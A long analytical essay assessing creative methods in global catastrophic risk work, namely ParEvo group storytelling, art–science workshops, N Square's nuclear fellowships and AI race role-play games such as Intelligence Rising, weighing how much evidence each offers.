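Beard's poem "Seeing is Believing" argues that people want to see the end of the world, so they imagine it as something visible and sudden, like a flood or an asteroid. The endings they should fear most may be slow failures of the systems they rely on. It's a good point, but CSER had made much the same one in its exhibition guide three years earlier. The poem also wrongly credits Walter Alvarez, who helped discover that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs, with measuring the explosion over Hiroshima. Walter was four years old at the time, and it was his father, the physicist Luis Alvarez, who measured the blast. A researcher who wants to use poetry to investigate risk needs someone to check it for errors.

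### ParEvo

CSER has also used ParEvo, a method of group storytelling that leaves more evidence. It is a web application by Rick Davies, a consultant who evaluates aid programmes, and it imitates evolution, with paragraphs in place of organisms. *Enabling the Participatory Exploration of Alternative Futures With ParEvo* (Davies, Beard and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works.

A facilitator writes an opening paragraph. Each participant, alone and anonymously, adds a paragraph about what happens next. Everyone then reads all the versions, picks one and continues it. A storyline branches if several people continue it and ends if nobody does. After about eight rounds, the group has a tree of storylines, and the participants say which of the remaining ones they find most and least likely, and most and least desirable.

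ParEvo is an interesting comparison because no creative professional takes part. If researchers can get the benefit by writing stories for one another, they may need good rules more than an artist. Anonymity could also have some of the effect that the Climate Centre expects from humour, because participants can describe the failure of a colleague's favourite policy without signing their names.

After an internal trial in June 2021, CSER ran an exercise that November on how to govern biotechnology research, and another in April 2022 on the future of existential risk studies. CEDIL's *The collaborative exploration of alternative futures* (2022), a webinar announcement from a research programme on international development, gives the number of experts in a recent CSER exercise as 11, which fits the November exercise. Participants wrote 93 per cent of the expected paragraphs in November and 96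 per cent in April.

The most useful result was the disagreement among participants. In both exercises, participants judged some storylines in opposite ways. The biotechnology exercise produced three such conflicts, two of them about whether a future was desirable. The exercise on existential risk studies produced four, three of them about likelihood. Some people in the field therefore thought a particular future for their own profession was the most likely of those presented, while others thought it was the least likely, and they may not have known that they disagreed. The numbers are very small, and finding a disagreement does not resolve it, but these conflicts are better evidence of hidden assumptions than participants saying they enjoyed the day.

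Davies and colleagues also tried to measure how widely each group had explored. They counted 53 links between the surviving storylines in the first exercise and 30 in the second, so the first group's stories were further apart. Later in the same chapter they suggest that the second group was slightly more exploratory, which doesn't fit these counts, though they add that it is hard to tell. Even a group that explored widely could have missed the future that matters.

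The second exercise did lead to stated conclusions. In *Exploring Futures for the Science of Global Risk*, Beard, Cooke and colleagues (2023) say they believe it was the first time the field had applied such techniques to itself. They concluded that the global risk community needs ways to resolve conflicts, should plan for how its research may interact with real risks, and should think harder about what it wants to achieve and how it would know if it had succeeded. These lessons are sensible, and a community that advises governments on foresight ought to have thought of them. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether an ordinary away day would have produced the same lessons.

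Users have found several limits. CSER warns that taking part can be stressful and time-consuming, and says many participants would like more opportunity to reflect on the stories afterwards. Davies (2024), in *Integrating foresight and evaluation*, reports that an exercise produces about 15,000 words on average, that analysing them takes a long time, and that some facilitators had to learn how to do it as they went. He expects language models to help with this, and they have already produced promising summaries.

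A more serious gap is that facilitators have paid little attention to why participants pick one paragraph over another. These choices decide which futures survive, and a participant might continue a storyline because it is plausible, because it is well written or for no reason. If participants choose the best-written paragraphs, the surviving futures may not be the most plausible. Facilitators also run their exercises so differently that Davies can only partly compare them.

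Small groups also leave out perspectives. The International Civil Society Centre, which used ParEvo to study threats to civic freedoms, tried to include a range of people in a group of at most 15. Even so, its *Anticipating civic space futures* lists business and religious leaders among the missing perspectives. A group of 11 biotechnology experts will also miss some perspectives, and its members are badly placed to notice which ones.

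### Changing how experts think

Experts use ParEvo to describe what might happen. Through their project "People & Patterns", Ingram and the playwright Sarah Woods, a visitor to CSER from April 2023 to January 2024, wanted to change how experts think about it. In CSER's *Inter-disciplinary Exploration Into How We Think About Global Risk Workshop*, they blame "20th century linear, mechanistic thinking" for leaving institutions unable to cope with hazards that affect one another. They proposed to use "creative systems tools" to examine the stories behind current policies, and to develop new ones with a group of experts, thinkers and artists.

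CSER's invitation, *Workshop to Explore Nuclear Cultures*, asks readers whether discussion of nuclear decisions has ever seemed formulaic or dominated by group-think, and whether people were talking past one another. It also asks readers whether they have noticed their own contribution to this. That last question is uncomfortable for a specialist, and a playwright is well qualified to ask it because her job is to write convincing lines for people who disagree.

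In July 2023 Woods and Ingram took the project to the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research institute in Austria. About 15 of its researchers spent three hours on how dominant narratives, systems such as energy, food and defence, and their underlying assumptions reinforce one another and worsen global catastrophic risks. They then discussed what could replace these narratives, systems and assumptions. According to IIASA's *People and Patterns*, the researchers' insights "significantly enriched" CSER's attempts to map these systems, and smaller meetings about research ideas and possible collaborations followed. IIASA doesn't say what Woods and Ingram changed on their map.

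In arguing for this approach, Woods and Ingram say that a greater inner ability to handle complexity and to work with people one disagrees with "will have the deepest causal impact" on reducing the threats. They don't compare it with other ways of reducing a threat, such as a treaty or a stockpile of vaccines, though better thinking may come before better policy.

A more detailed account of researchers changing their minds comes from sustainability communication. In 2023, three researchers in science communication and the graphic artist Sofie Louise Dam ran three workshops in Copenhagen, the last one online, with about 50 people at each. Dam was supposed to draw a picture after each workshop to help participants remember it. The researchers expected to help her finish the drawings, but they ended up using them to decide what the next workshop should be about.

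After the first workshop, Dam drew a tilted hourglass with "persuasion" in one half and "democracy" in the other. The researchers had thought of themselves as firmly on the democratic side. When they discussed the picture, they realised they had been using democratic methods to persuade, because they had invited people to create something together but had already decided that it should promote sustainability. For the second workshop they made the tasks more open and brought in physical materials, and participants began to fold their paper maps and look for scissors to cut holes in them. Dam then drew a friendly dragon and, after the last workshop, a court jester with several faces. By the end, the researchers had stopped dividing communication into good and bad kinds and begun to ask how the two can exist in the same piece of work. They took these questions into a research programme that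 runs until 2027.

The hourglass drawing looks like an example of an artist changing a scientist's question, which the art–science pairs in Albuquerque had not produced. But the drawing may not have been the only cause, because a speaker at the first workshop had already asked whether democratic communication is a luxury in an emergency, and the participants had discussed it. The drawing seems to have led the researchers to apply that question to themselves. Only the researchers have reported this change, and it concerned their view of communication, which is their own subject. The same drawing would have given a climate scientist less reason to revise their views about the climate.

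### The panel at EASST 2026

By 2026 researchers at CSER were putting the argument to scholars who study science. Bland, Sundaram and Avin convened a combined panel and workshop on proximity and existential risk for the September conference of the European Association for the Study of Science and Technology (EASST) in Krakow. They planned to demonstrate practical exercises that bring distant futures into the present. Avin had earlier helped create Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the future of AI.

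Critics say that existential risk studies concentrates on a few futures that elites favour, and relies on ethical assumptions that most of the world doesn't share. Bland and colleagues accept that assessments of unprecedented events can shut out other possibilities, and they want methods that let more people say what concerns them. This gives a reason for creative exercises besides overcoming paralysis. If the critics are right, though, juggling together will not make a group of existential risk researchers much more imaginative, and it matters more who else takes part.

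In the panel contribution *Cross-Impact Balance Meets Serious Gaming*, Brauner, Moschner and Hölzlberger try to make room for imagination without losing the analysis. They start from a method in which experts judge how each development would help or hinder the others, and an algorithm then looks for combinations that fit together. They turned this method into a serious game and tested it with stakeholders in three case studies of future water conflicts in Germany. Players can change the factors and try out scenarios that the algorithm would normally reject as inconsistent, while still tracing how one factor affects another. When a player insists on a future that the model rules out, either the player has made a mistake or the model has left something out, and the group can go through the factors to see which.

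## The case for making designers and writers members of the nuclear risk field

If it matters who takes part, a one-day workshop is a weak remedy because the outsiders leave when it ends. Some people think a field short of new ideas should instead admit designers, writers and other outsiders as colleagues and keep them for years. Outsiders who stay have time to learn the subject and earn the experts' trust. They can also help choose which problems to work on, which artists hired for an afternoon aren't asked to do. The clearest attempt at this was N Square, which five American funders launched in 2014 to find new ways of working on nuclear threats. The funders were the MacArthur, Hewlett and Skoll foundations, the Carnegie Corporation of New York and the Ploughshares Fund.

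N Square's managing director, Erika Gregory, thought nuclear experts had become predictable. Kantor (2023), in *Interview with Erika Gregory (N Square)*, records a colleague's joke that the experts might as well hold up numbered auction paddles, since everyone already knows argument number three. Gregory also recalled a funder who paid for nuclear experts to meet peace-builders and called it the least effective meeting she had ever funded, because the nuclear experts could not stop talking to one another.

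In 2019, N Square began interviewing nuclear professionals in Washington, more than 70 in all. Many described a static, competitive field in which it was dangerous to challenge the norms. The interviews are stronger evidence that the field has a problem than that adding designers and writers would solve it. Junior analysts who are afraid to contradict their seniors may already have plenty of new ideas, and bringing in a screenwriter won't necessarily make it safer to voice them.

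### From grants to fellows

According to *After Eight* (2023), N Square's review of its first eight years, the organization spent its first two years mainly using its funders' money to give early grants to outside projects that other funders might have thought too speculative or "fringe". The staff found this unsatisfying because they felt they were paying for one event after another without changing the institutions and habits of thought behind them.

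They also published a guide for outsiders that divided nuclear work into verbs such as "detect", "negotiate" and "verify", so that a game designer or a neuroscientist could see where their skills might fit. To the staff's surprise, engineers and political scientists at Sandia National Laboratories responded to it too. N Square and its partners then took 50 people to Santa Fe for a week. The group included weapons-laboratory staff, financiers, artists, media producers, and advocates and critics of deterrence, the idea that the threat of retaliation prevents a nuclear attack. The week went well enough for N Square to set up a recurring fellowship, the Innovators Network, whose fellows included scientists, diplomats, game designers and Hollywood screenwriters.

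N Square aimed for roughly equal numbers of nuclear experts and people from other fields in its first cohort. *Signals for the Future*, N Square's book about that cohort, describes how four teams interviewed experts, settled on a problem, built prototypes and revised them in response to criticism. Over twelve months, the whole cohort met twice in person and once by video, each team met once on its own, and the teams held video calls every week or two. That came to about fifteen days per fellow, much more than a workshop, but whether the fellows became members of the field depended on what they did afterwards.

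Some designers stayed involved. The Center for Complexity at the Rhode Island School of Design (RISD) took part in the first cohort as fellows and returned to help run the second. The first cohort ran from 2017 to 2018 and the second from 2018 to 2019, according to RISD's *N Square Innovators Network*. The second cohort worked on education, art, public attitudes to nuclear weapons, and disinformation. RISD's facilitators led the teams on art and disinformation, so designers were by then directing some of the work.

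The handover took place at a summit at RISD from 13 to 16 November 2018. RISD's announcement, *Rhode Island School of Design and N Square Collaborate* (2018), described the summit as a mix of design classes and workshops on nuclear topics. On 15 November the first cohort opened an exhibition, also called "Signals for the Future". Nearly 80 members of the network came. Unlike the art in Ground Zero Earth, the exhibits were mostly proposals for tools and services. After the presentations, the fellows talked with philanthropists who fund nuclear work.

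One proposal, NuCorps, would have placed teams of former fellows inside government agencies, laboratories and charities for either one to three months or six to twelve months. The fellows who proposed it wrote that it was hard to bring what they had learned into their everyday jobs. They were in effect asking for a longer membership than the fellowship had given them. N Square's 2023 list of launched projects does not include NuCorps.

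### What became of the projects

Datayo went furthest, as a website for pooling public data, such as satellite images and shipping records, so that journalists and small states could spot nuclear threats without an intelligence agency. Its mocked-up screens show analysts discussing a suspicious ship that has sailed from North Korea to the invented country of Mallowmarsh. The Skoll Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation gave $50,000, and the One Earth Future Foundation added $100,000 to launch the website. By 2023 Datayo was a project of the Open Nuclear Network in Vienna.

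This is a real outcome, but it is little evidence of what writers or artists contribute, because the eleven-member team included a design strategist and a technologist but no artist, game designer or screenwriter. Two members were from Carnegie and one was from One Earth Future, so the team had less trouble finding money than most inventors do.

The web series *Getting Bombed*, in which nuclear experts tell stories while getting drunk, was closer to screenwriters' work. Kate Folb, who directs a University of Southern California programme that advises Hollywood writers, produced it with a television company, and a comedian hosted it. It premiered in 2020, and its four episodes drew nearly 40,000 views on YouTube. Gregory told Kantor that about 12 million people saw one episode of the political drama *Madam Secretary* about a possible nuclear detonation. Folb's programme had worked on that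 episode with N Square's support. Helping the writers of an existing show is probably a more effective way to reach the public than making a new one.

Pedro Reyes's inflatable mushroom cloud also came out of the network. Rachel Bronson of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and the curator Pedro Alonzo formed their partnership as fellows, and RISD traces the inspiration for the project to the 2018 workshop. The cloud went up in Mexico City in 2020, two years before it appeared in Times Square, to commemorate the treaty that bans nuclear weapons from Latin America and the Caribbean. In 2023 N Square expected it to travel to Stockholm, Oslo, Santa Fe and Singapore. Bronson and Alonzo kept working together long after their fellowship, whereas a publisher who hires an artist for one event has little reason to keep in touch. Still, their project attracted public attention, as a commissioned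 sculpture would have done.

N Square came closest to changing a law when its staff introduced the journalist Lesley Blume to Tina Cordova, who campaigns for people exposed to fallout from the first atomic test, in New Mexico in 1945. Cordova became a main source for Blume's article in *National Geographic*. Every member of the House Judiciary Committee received the article, and the committee later passed a compensation bill with votes from both parties. In December 2023 Gregory said the legislation was still under consideration. The bill dealt with harm the United States had already done, not directly with the risk of nuclear war.

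The one fairly clear case of an expert taking up a new line of work is Cindy Vestergaard, a nuclear specialist at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. In 2017, N Square sponsored her to attend a technology conference, where she learned about blockchain, a way of keeping shared records that are hard to alter. She and five colleagues took a course in it, and she later helped build a prototype for tracking a country's nuclear material. The outsiders who influenced her were technology teachers, not artists or writers.

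Much of the funding was also for communication. The MacArthur Foundation has given more than $6.5 million since 2015 to organisations that use the creative arts and journalism to address nuclear threats, according to its *Bringing Creative Voices to Nuclear Challenges*. Recipients included N Square, RISD and Inkstick Media, a publisher of foreign-policy journalism. Emma Belcher, who ran the foundation's nuclear programme, said the grants were meant to challenge "status quo thinking" and to include people whom the field had excluded. The foundation's examples are mostly works for the public, such as an animated film about displaced Marshall Islanders and a virtual-reality version of a false missile alarm. These works may be worth funding, but they support the case for reaching outsiders more than the case for changing the field.

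### N Square's account of its failures

N Square was unusually frank about what went wrong with its fourth cohort, which consisted almost entirely of staff from nuclear charities who wanted to improve how their field worked. Afterwards they told N Square where they needed more support, and it provided only some of it. One participant found the meetings therapeutic but could not see how to use the resulting tools on the problems the group had identified. Another professional said the support seemed to disappear once the programme ended. This is a serious failure if the aim is to admit people as colleagues, and it affected people who already worked in the field.

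The evaluation was weaker than the programme needed. At the start, the funders agreed not to set specific targets because they did not know what innovation in this field would look like. That was reasonable for a two-year pilot but harder to defend after eight years. N Square paid for an outside evaluation for a time, but the staff and funders decided to stop. In N Square's *Where We've Tripped Up (And What It Taught Us)*, the staff admit that they collected less data as a result and had to rely on anecdotes and surveys. One funder wanted more analysis of what had or hadn't made an impact, and why.

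The survey evidence is thin. Forty-nine people answered a survey in November 2022, and they valued N Square's connections, its courses and the variety of people they met. In a survey of fellows, 93 per cent expected to gain new insight into ways of reducing nuclear threats, and 79 per cent said they had learned new skills or come across new topics. N Square does not say how many fellows answered. Oddly, about a fifth reported neither new skills nor new topics, though the programme existed to introduce people to unfamiliar fields.

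The review also lists fellows who went on to important jobs. Deborah Rosenblum became an assistant secretary of defense, and Corey Hinderstein took a senior post in the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons and non-proliferation. The staff have a "hunch" that such people will call on the network from their new posts, and they may be right. But Rosenblum was already executive vice president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a large non-profit, when she became a fellow, and she would have been a strong candidate for the defense post without training in design.

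### Horizon 2045

In 2019 N Square, NTI and RISD's Center for Complexity founded Horizon 2045, which aims to end the era of nuclear weapons by 2045, a century after their first use. RISD's *Center for Complexity Working to End Threat of Nuclear War* reports $1.2 million in early funding, divided among the three partners. RISD, a design school, has a share of the budget and a say in the project's aims, which is about as close as designers have come to full membership in this field.

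The partners' main product was a map of the beliefs and behaviour that keep nuclear weapons in place, drawn as loops of cause and effect. One nuclear expert, whom N Square does not name, called it "a completely new way of conceiving the nuclear threat". This is the kind of effect we would expect if the argument is right, though the expert isn't quoted as revising any particular judgement. Designers also don't deserve all the credit for the map, which owes a good deal to Jewlya Lynn, a consultant on systems thinking.

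N Square no longer operates under its own name. It announced that it would merge with Horizon 2045 on 1 January 2024, and in spring 2024 Horizon 2045 began a partnership with Ploughshares, one of N Square's original funders. Ploughshares' *Partnerships* describes N Square as "the initiative that grew into Horizon 2045". The partners' main joint programme is the Nuclear Futures Fellowship, whose eight-person third cohort began with an intensive course in Washington in early August 2026, according to Ploughshares' *Nuclear Futures Fellows*.

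This fellowship is for leaders and emerging leaders in the nuclear field. The nine fellows of 2025 included one artist-in-residence, and the others came mainly from arms control groups and research centres, with one from Los Alamos National Laboratory. The fellows study systems thinking and strategic foresight, a set of methods for preparing for several possible futures. N Square had set out to fill about half the places in its first cohort with outsiders. Its successor gives them about one place in nine and mostly teaches their methods to insiders. This is cheaper and may be enough if the methods were what mattered, but it loses much of the original idea if the outsiders themselves mattered more.

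### Which newcomers, and how much they know

*Democratising Risk* (Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, 2021) argues from within existential risk studies that the field's most influential approach mixes an unrepresentative moral outlook with the analysis of extinction, and neglects what other disciplines know about assessing risk. Among other remedies, it proposes diversifying the field and making its policy recommendations more democratic.

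Their complaint is about whose values and which methods shape the research, so it is not a particular reason to admit designers. N Square's kind of diversity would only partly address it. Most of the fellows came from the United States or Britain, and N Square screened applicants for commitment to collaboration. A game designer from New York can bring a new method to a group of nuclear analysts and still share most of their assumptions.

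Specialists may also doubt that newcomers know enough to help. N Square itself called the issues complex, the language arcane and the field secretive. An outsider could easily spend a year on an idea that inspectors rejected decades ago, and experts would have to take time to explain why.

Gregory answered that N Square's staff did not need to be nuclear experts, because the field already had plenty, but did need to learn fast enough to be credible in conversation. This is a good answer for people who run meetings, but less convincing for colleagues who are supposed to help decide which problems matter.

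Tom Weis, the industrial designer who ran the card exercise at Sandia, conceded more when he told RISD that designers "can't even come close to having an impact" until they understand the culture and constraints of the disciplines they want to help. If he is right, designers' ignorance of the field is a stronger objection to hiring one for a day than to keeping one for years. N Square likewise found, when it tried to hand its fellowship over to other organisations, that the understanding of the field it had developed over years did not transfer easily. But if learning the field takes that long, fifteen days a year is too little for most newcomers, and those who stay long enough to learn what the experts know may also pick up their habits of thought.

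Weis did stay. He came across N Square at a conference in 2015, taught courses on design and global security, and founded a design firm whose clients include nuclear organisations. In 2022 the firm worked with N Square and a group of futurists for the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Thirty-five people from 17 organisations spent months imagining the agency's work in 2057, its centenary year. For the agency's symposium on inspections, the designers helped turn the results into a deck of cards about trends and three rooms that represented different futures. In a closing poll, about 80 per cent of participants said such work was valuable and they needed more of it. N Square wrote a few months later that the results were already informing "various efforts", but did not name any.

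## The case for role-playing games built with game designers

Some catastrophes would result from the decisions of powerful groups competing with one another. In a race to build advanced AI, each company acts on what it expects its rivals and its government to do, and each choice changes which outcomes are still possible. A role-play simulation is a serious game in which players take the roles of governments, firms or other groups and deal with the consequences of their decisions. Supporters think people understand this kind of risk better by making such decisions themselves than by hearing the risk described. For example, a player who has signed a treaty and then broken it knows how tempting it was to break it.

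In *Science 2030*, Brammer, Vora and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which has co-designed a game about AI and science, argue for role-playing games built with game designers. They value forecasts and written scenarios, but argue that neither makes people "grapple with the messiness of human decision-making".

*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) lists five conditions, taken from earlier writers, that make role-play suitable: the outcome depends on how several parties' decisions interact, nobody knows the full range of choices, large organisations may have to work together, the changes could be large, and the decision makers are in conflict. A race to advanced AI meets all five. A giant volcanic eruption meets fewer, because it doesn't result from competition between people.

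Their best evidence is about forecasting. In research they cite, both experts and novices were bad at predicting decisions in conflicts when told to imagine themselves in the other person's position. Groups who acted out the parts together came much closer to what the real parties had decided. This is a good reason to use role-play for prediction, but it doesn't show that the players understood the conflict better afterwards.

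### Intelligence Rising

In July 2017, Avin visited the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, and role-played the future of AI with two researchers, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page. According to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, the role-play "did not end well". Over the next two years, Avin developed the role-play with James Fox, an Oxford computer scientist, and Ross Gruetzemacher, who studies forecasts of AI.

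A five-day workshop at Oxford in 2019 produced the first version with a full set of rules. When the pandemic forced the game online in 2020, the team drew on more people, including Lara Mani, who later co-hosted the September 2022 workshop. These people added expertise in risk communication and game design, according to *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025). Neither the paper nor CSER seems to credit any particular rule to the game designers, so their contribution is hard to separate from the researchers'.

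In the standard game, four teams play the US government, the Chinese government and two technology companies, usually Google's parent company Alphabet and the Chinese firm Tencent. Each round represents two years and lasts about half an hour. Every team has a budget, hard power for military action, soft power for influence, and cyber power for hacking and defence.

The teams negotiate, then each commits to two actions without knowing what the others have chosen. They describe these actions in their own words and may keep one secret. They also assign their AI researchers, called "talent" in the game, to technologies on a chart where each advance unlocks later ones. The facilitator then resolves all the moves together, usually with six-sided dice on which a five or six means success. Teams learn the results of their secret actions privately, and the facilitator tells everyone how the world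 has changed.

*A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the briefing for players, gives two ways to win. A team can keep one of its powers or its budget three points ahead of everyone else's for a full round, or it can safely develop "transformative" AI. Transformative AI means either artificial general intelligence (AGI) or a broad set of AI services that together could do much the same work. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or if anyone develops transformative AI without enough safety measures.

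The facilitator decides many questions that are not settled by dice, such as whether an American president can nationalise Alphabet or how safe a new AI system is.

### A round that went wrong

Five people from an AI safety training programme played one of the online games with Gruetzemacher as facilitator, and three of them published accounts of it. In the early rounds the United States and China negotiated the "Singapore Agreement", named after the voice channel where they mostly talked. Under it, each government would stop its own company from making AI more capable, and everyone would share safety research.

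After a few rounds, the agreement was in trouble. Companies that no player controlled had not signed it, and the facilitator had them continue their research. China had also been using secret actions to build up cyber power and was close to the three-point lead that would win the game.

The American team therefore told Alphabet that it would ignore research on autonomous cyber weapons, which the agreement forbade. Alphabet researched human-level decision-making instead, which left it one step short of AGI. Alphabet's player had wanted to do this secretly but didn't understand how secret actions worked, so everyone saw it. The American team had already used both its actions and had about two minutes to respond. It didn't think to ask whether it could send troops against its own company.

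In one game, the facilitator told China that the world would condone an attack, and China spent three points of hard power and seven of cyber power on one. Alphabet lost most of its researchers, and its last attempt at AGI failed. The United States retaliated with nuclear weapons, but China still won. China then spent years checking its own AI, and the facilitator rolled a ten-sided die to determine whether the system was safe. It was, and China imposed communist rule on the world.

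One of the American players wrote that the ten minutes in which the treaty collapsed gave them their first gut feeling for the kind of mistake that could destroy everyone, which a lecture would be unlikely to do. But the game's timetable imposed the two-minute limit, and real governments can take more than two actions in two years. The person playing China also doubted that governments would know so clearly what Alphabet was doing, or that so few people could direct so much.

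The same American player had realised that a Chinese victory would be better than a catastrophe for everyone, but felt that acting on this would spoil a competitive game. Avin had wanted to avoid this sort of problem. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) faults fiction as a guide to the future partly because it has to entertain, though games have to entertain too. He says that his comparison of fiction, expert forecasts and group exercises led directly to Intelligence Rising.

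The result also depended on who was playing, and another group might have kept the treaty. The person playing China had played before, expected the others to cooperate, and asked for the role to outmanoeuvre them.

### From free-form play to fixed rules

In the free-form version, players chose their own roles, which could include charities, health services or the United Nations, and could try anything they had time for. The facilitator had to judge on the spot whether each action worked. Avin and his co-authors admitted that the results therefore depended heavily on the facilitator's "world model". Facilitators needed to know about AI research, business strategy and relations between great powers, and to improvise a story from all three, which few people can do.

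The team then fixed the roles, powers and resources, the possible technologies, and the ways of resolving actions and generating random events. According to CSER, this made sessions more consistent, let a wider range of people take part fully, reduced the expertise facilitators needed, and made patterns across games easier to spot.

The rules needed several revisions. Some players of an early version had so many technologies to choose from that they picked at random or settled for the first one that looked good enough. The designers later reduced the technology chart to two lanes, one for AI that models language and the world and one for AI that learns by acting in increasingly complex environments. They also added "concerns", which are harmful side effects of new products. Players can try to reduce these side effects.

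The players lost some of their freedom. With only four teams, nobody represents a country without a leading AI company, or the people whose jobs disappear. The designers defend this in the preprint of the later paper, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues' *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). They write that actors in the free-form games who could neither develop advanced AI nor govern it had few actions open to them and rarely changed the outcome. That may be true of the world as well, but the facilitator decided whether a charity's campaign succeeded, so a facilitator who expected such actors to have little influence could have made the game turn out that way.

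In Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), Gruetzemacher says that the codified game still takes four to five hours, or about three in an abbreviated form, and that attempts to shorten it further have failed. He also prefers to run it in person, because online players lose interest or start answering emails.

CSER lists five versions of the game, and the one for training AI researchers and senior decision makers is still free-form. Fixed rules probably help most when players don't know the subject, while experts with a good facilitator can manage without many of them.

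### What the facilitators saw

The 2020 paper describes an early stage of the work and presents its findings as preliminary. It covers tests of the game at more than 30 events, with between 3 and 70 participants. Most players said they would like to play again.

The 2025 paper in the journal *Futures* covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. At least 39 of the games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, and these people made up more than half the group in at least 25. The game therefore reaches a technical audience far more reliably than an exhibition does.

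Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not run any of the games, helped the three main facilitators list what they had learned and group their answers. The facilitators had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the evidence comes from their memory.

The facilitators remember the games following a fairly consistent pattern. Technology companies urged governments to take safety seriously but often neglected it themselves, and governments reacted late. In quite a few games, the side that was losing the race attacked the leader. Teams rarely agreed to slow down, and when they did, somebody usually broke the agreement.

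Their most striking observation is that no team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game and many players knew the dangers well. This is a little hard to reconcile with the online game that China won, in which China spent years checking its system before deploying it. China no longer had a serious rival by then, so perhaps players delay only when they have no close competitor.

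All this is based on the facilitators' experience rather than measurements of what players learned. The facilitators helped design the game, ran it and wrote the paper, and they acknowledge that this can bias them. They believe playing can change people's beliefs considerably, but they call this an impression from talking to players during and just after the games.

The best-documented change is in the facilitators, who became more worried that an AI race could lead to war and more willing to accept a Chinese victory in such a race if Western states kept their autonomy. One reason was that players acting as China tended to prioritize safety. But most players came from the United States and Europe, and the facilitators doubted whether confident performances were accurate, so the games are poor evidence of what the Chinese government would do.

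Better evidence may exist. CSER says that the team evaluates the game partly by asking players the same survey questions before and after a session, and that academic publications will follow "shortly". In 2024, Gruetzemacher and his co-authors said that a study of players based on surveys and interviews, with Mani as first author, was forthcoming. It appears not to have been published by early December 2026.

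### Other designers and their games

Randy Lubin, who runs the design studio Leveraged Play, makes what he calls foresight games. He started with *Machine Learning President*, a game from around 2017 about how technology could shape elections. He was designing a game about AI, automation and cities for the venture capital firm Lux Capital when it published an interview with him, *The challenges of complex risks in game design*. In it, he says he leaves players' actions open if the client wants to learn from them, but may give players a series of multiple-choice decisions if they are supposed to learn something specific.

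Several of Lubin's games are about content moderation. Players tend to start by thinking that a website can simply keep the good posts and delete the bad ones, and the games present them with increasingly difficult cases. Intelligence Rising is meant both to explore possible futures and to raise awareness of the risks, so sticking to one of Lubin's approaches would be difficult.

Lubin's method shows what a professional designer can add. He first settles the client's goals and limits, then develops perhaps a dozen one-sentence ideas at once, dropping some and combining others. Before testing a game, he talks through it with his collaborators, asking what each player might do at every point. This quickly exposes roles that leave a player with nothing useful to do, which a researcher focused on the model's accuracy could easily miss.

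He also thinks a role gives people an "alibi". An official can say something in character that would be politically awkward at work, and the group can discuss it in the debriefing. The Climate Centre hopes humour will do much the same, but a junior employee may be safer playing a role than making a joke.

David Finnigan, a playwright and game designer, believes that most games made for organisations fail. A typical client hands over a brief, waits months for a game, plays it once and then has nobody who can run it. In *Commissioning Games for Systems Change*, Finnigan recommends including a designer in the project team as a regular member, even for only one day a month. His recommendation applies N Square's argument for long-term membership to game designers. He has a stake in it because he works this way himself.

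Finnigan's main example is a World Bank project on earthquakes in Romania from 2021 to 2023. He attended the team's meetings and made simple games for particular groups, including one in which homeowners' associations decided which reinforcement work to do first. He says the project led Romania to commit to a new national strategy for reducing earthquake risk. Engineers and policy experts also worked on the project, so it is unclear how much the games contributed.

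The Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences (HvA) has tried a larger format, the megagame. On 3 December 2024, thirty students and staff members played its *Age of Intelligence* for three hours. They formed five teams, representing countries and technology companies with unequal resources, while two extra players took the roles of an environmental activist and an investigative journalist. Intelligence Rising leaves out people like these. During the game, the game master, Karel Millenaar, introduced a cyberattack that grounded all air traffic. Teams could no longer send representatives across the room, so they had to change their plans.

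Players described the game as chaotic, though not always as a complaint. One suggested that it is easy to compromise your morals when you have material goals to reach. In *Megagames as a Methodology to Foster Learning in Higher Education*, Palha analysed questionnaires from 28 participants and found that the most valuable experiences for students involved moral values and social skills. It is reasonable for a university to teach these, but learning them is different from better understanding how AI could cause a catastrophe.

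### Learning the designers' assumptions

Sceptics can object that players mostly learn what the designers already believed, and Lubin comes close to agreeing. He says that players with a goal will try to understand "the toy model that's baked into the game", and that a designer can bias the outcome, for instance by choosing "random" events in advance.

He is also willing to disregard part of a session afterwards if a very creative player behaved unrepresentatively. This is sensible when the player was being silly. But Avin and his co-authors value role-play partly because it produces outcomes nobody would have predicted, so a designer who discards the strangest results may discard the most useful ones. Danny Crichton, who interviewed Lubin and also designs games, recalled a session in which supposed opponents began cooperating "in a way that made no sense". They may have misunderstood their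 roles or found a solution he had missed.

The objection applies to some of the findings from Intelligence Rising. Its designers wrote the rules so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, and then reported that companies outpaced governments in most games. They also made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, hoping players would conclude that it might be faster than the players had thought. The designers told players about this assumption in the debriefings, and later found that the game's pace had been closer to reality than their own estimates. They deserve credit for that, but it doesn't show that their assumptions about treaties were right.

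Finnigan warns against games whose form contradicts their subject, such as a competitive race about sharing a river's water. Intelligence Rising is a race, which suits its subject if AI development really is one. But many people who worry about AI want governments and companies to stop treating it as a race, and a player who spends four hours trying to win may come away thinking there was never an alternative to racing.

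Like reports and lectures, role-playing games contain assumptions, but players have more opportunity to challenge them. After a game of Intelligence Rising, the facilitator reveals the secret moves and asks players to record any disagreement with how they were resolved. The designers also added a mechanism for computing power at one participant's request, whereas readers of a report can rarely get its model changed.

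This safeguard works best with players who know enough to recognise a bad assumption, so experts should be harder to mislead than students. It works less well when the experts share the designers' outlook, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues report finding most groups by word of mouth, largely among people already interested in AI risk. The American player who regretted the collapse of the Singapore Agreement suggested a version in which all the teams could win together. If teams still raced under those rules, it would be harder to blame the racing on the designers.

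## The objection that vivid stories distort judgement of risk

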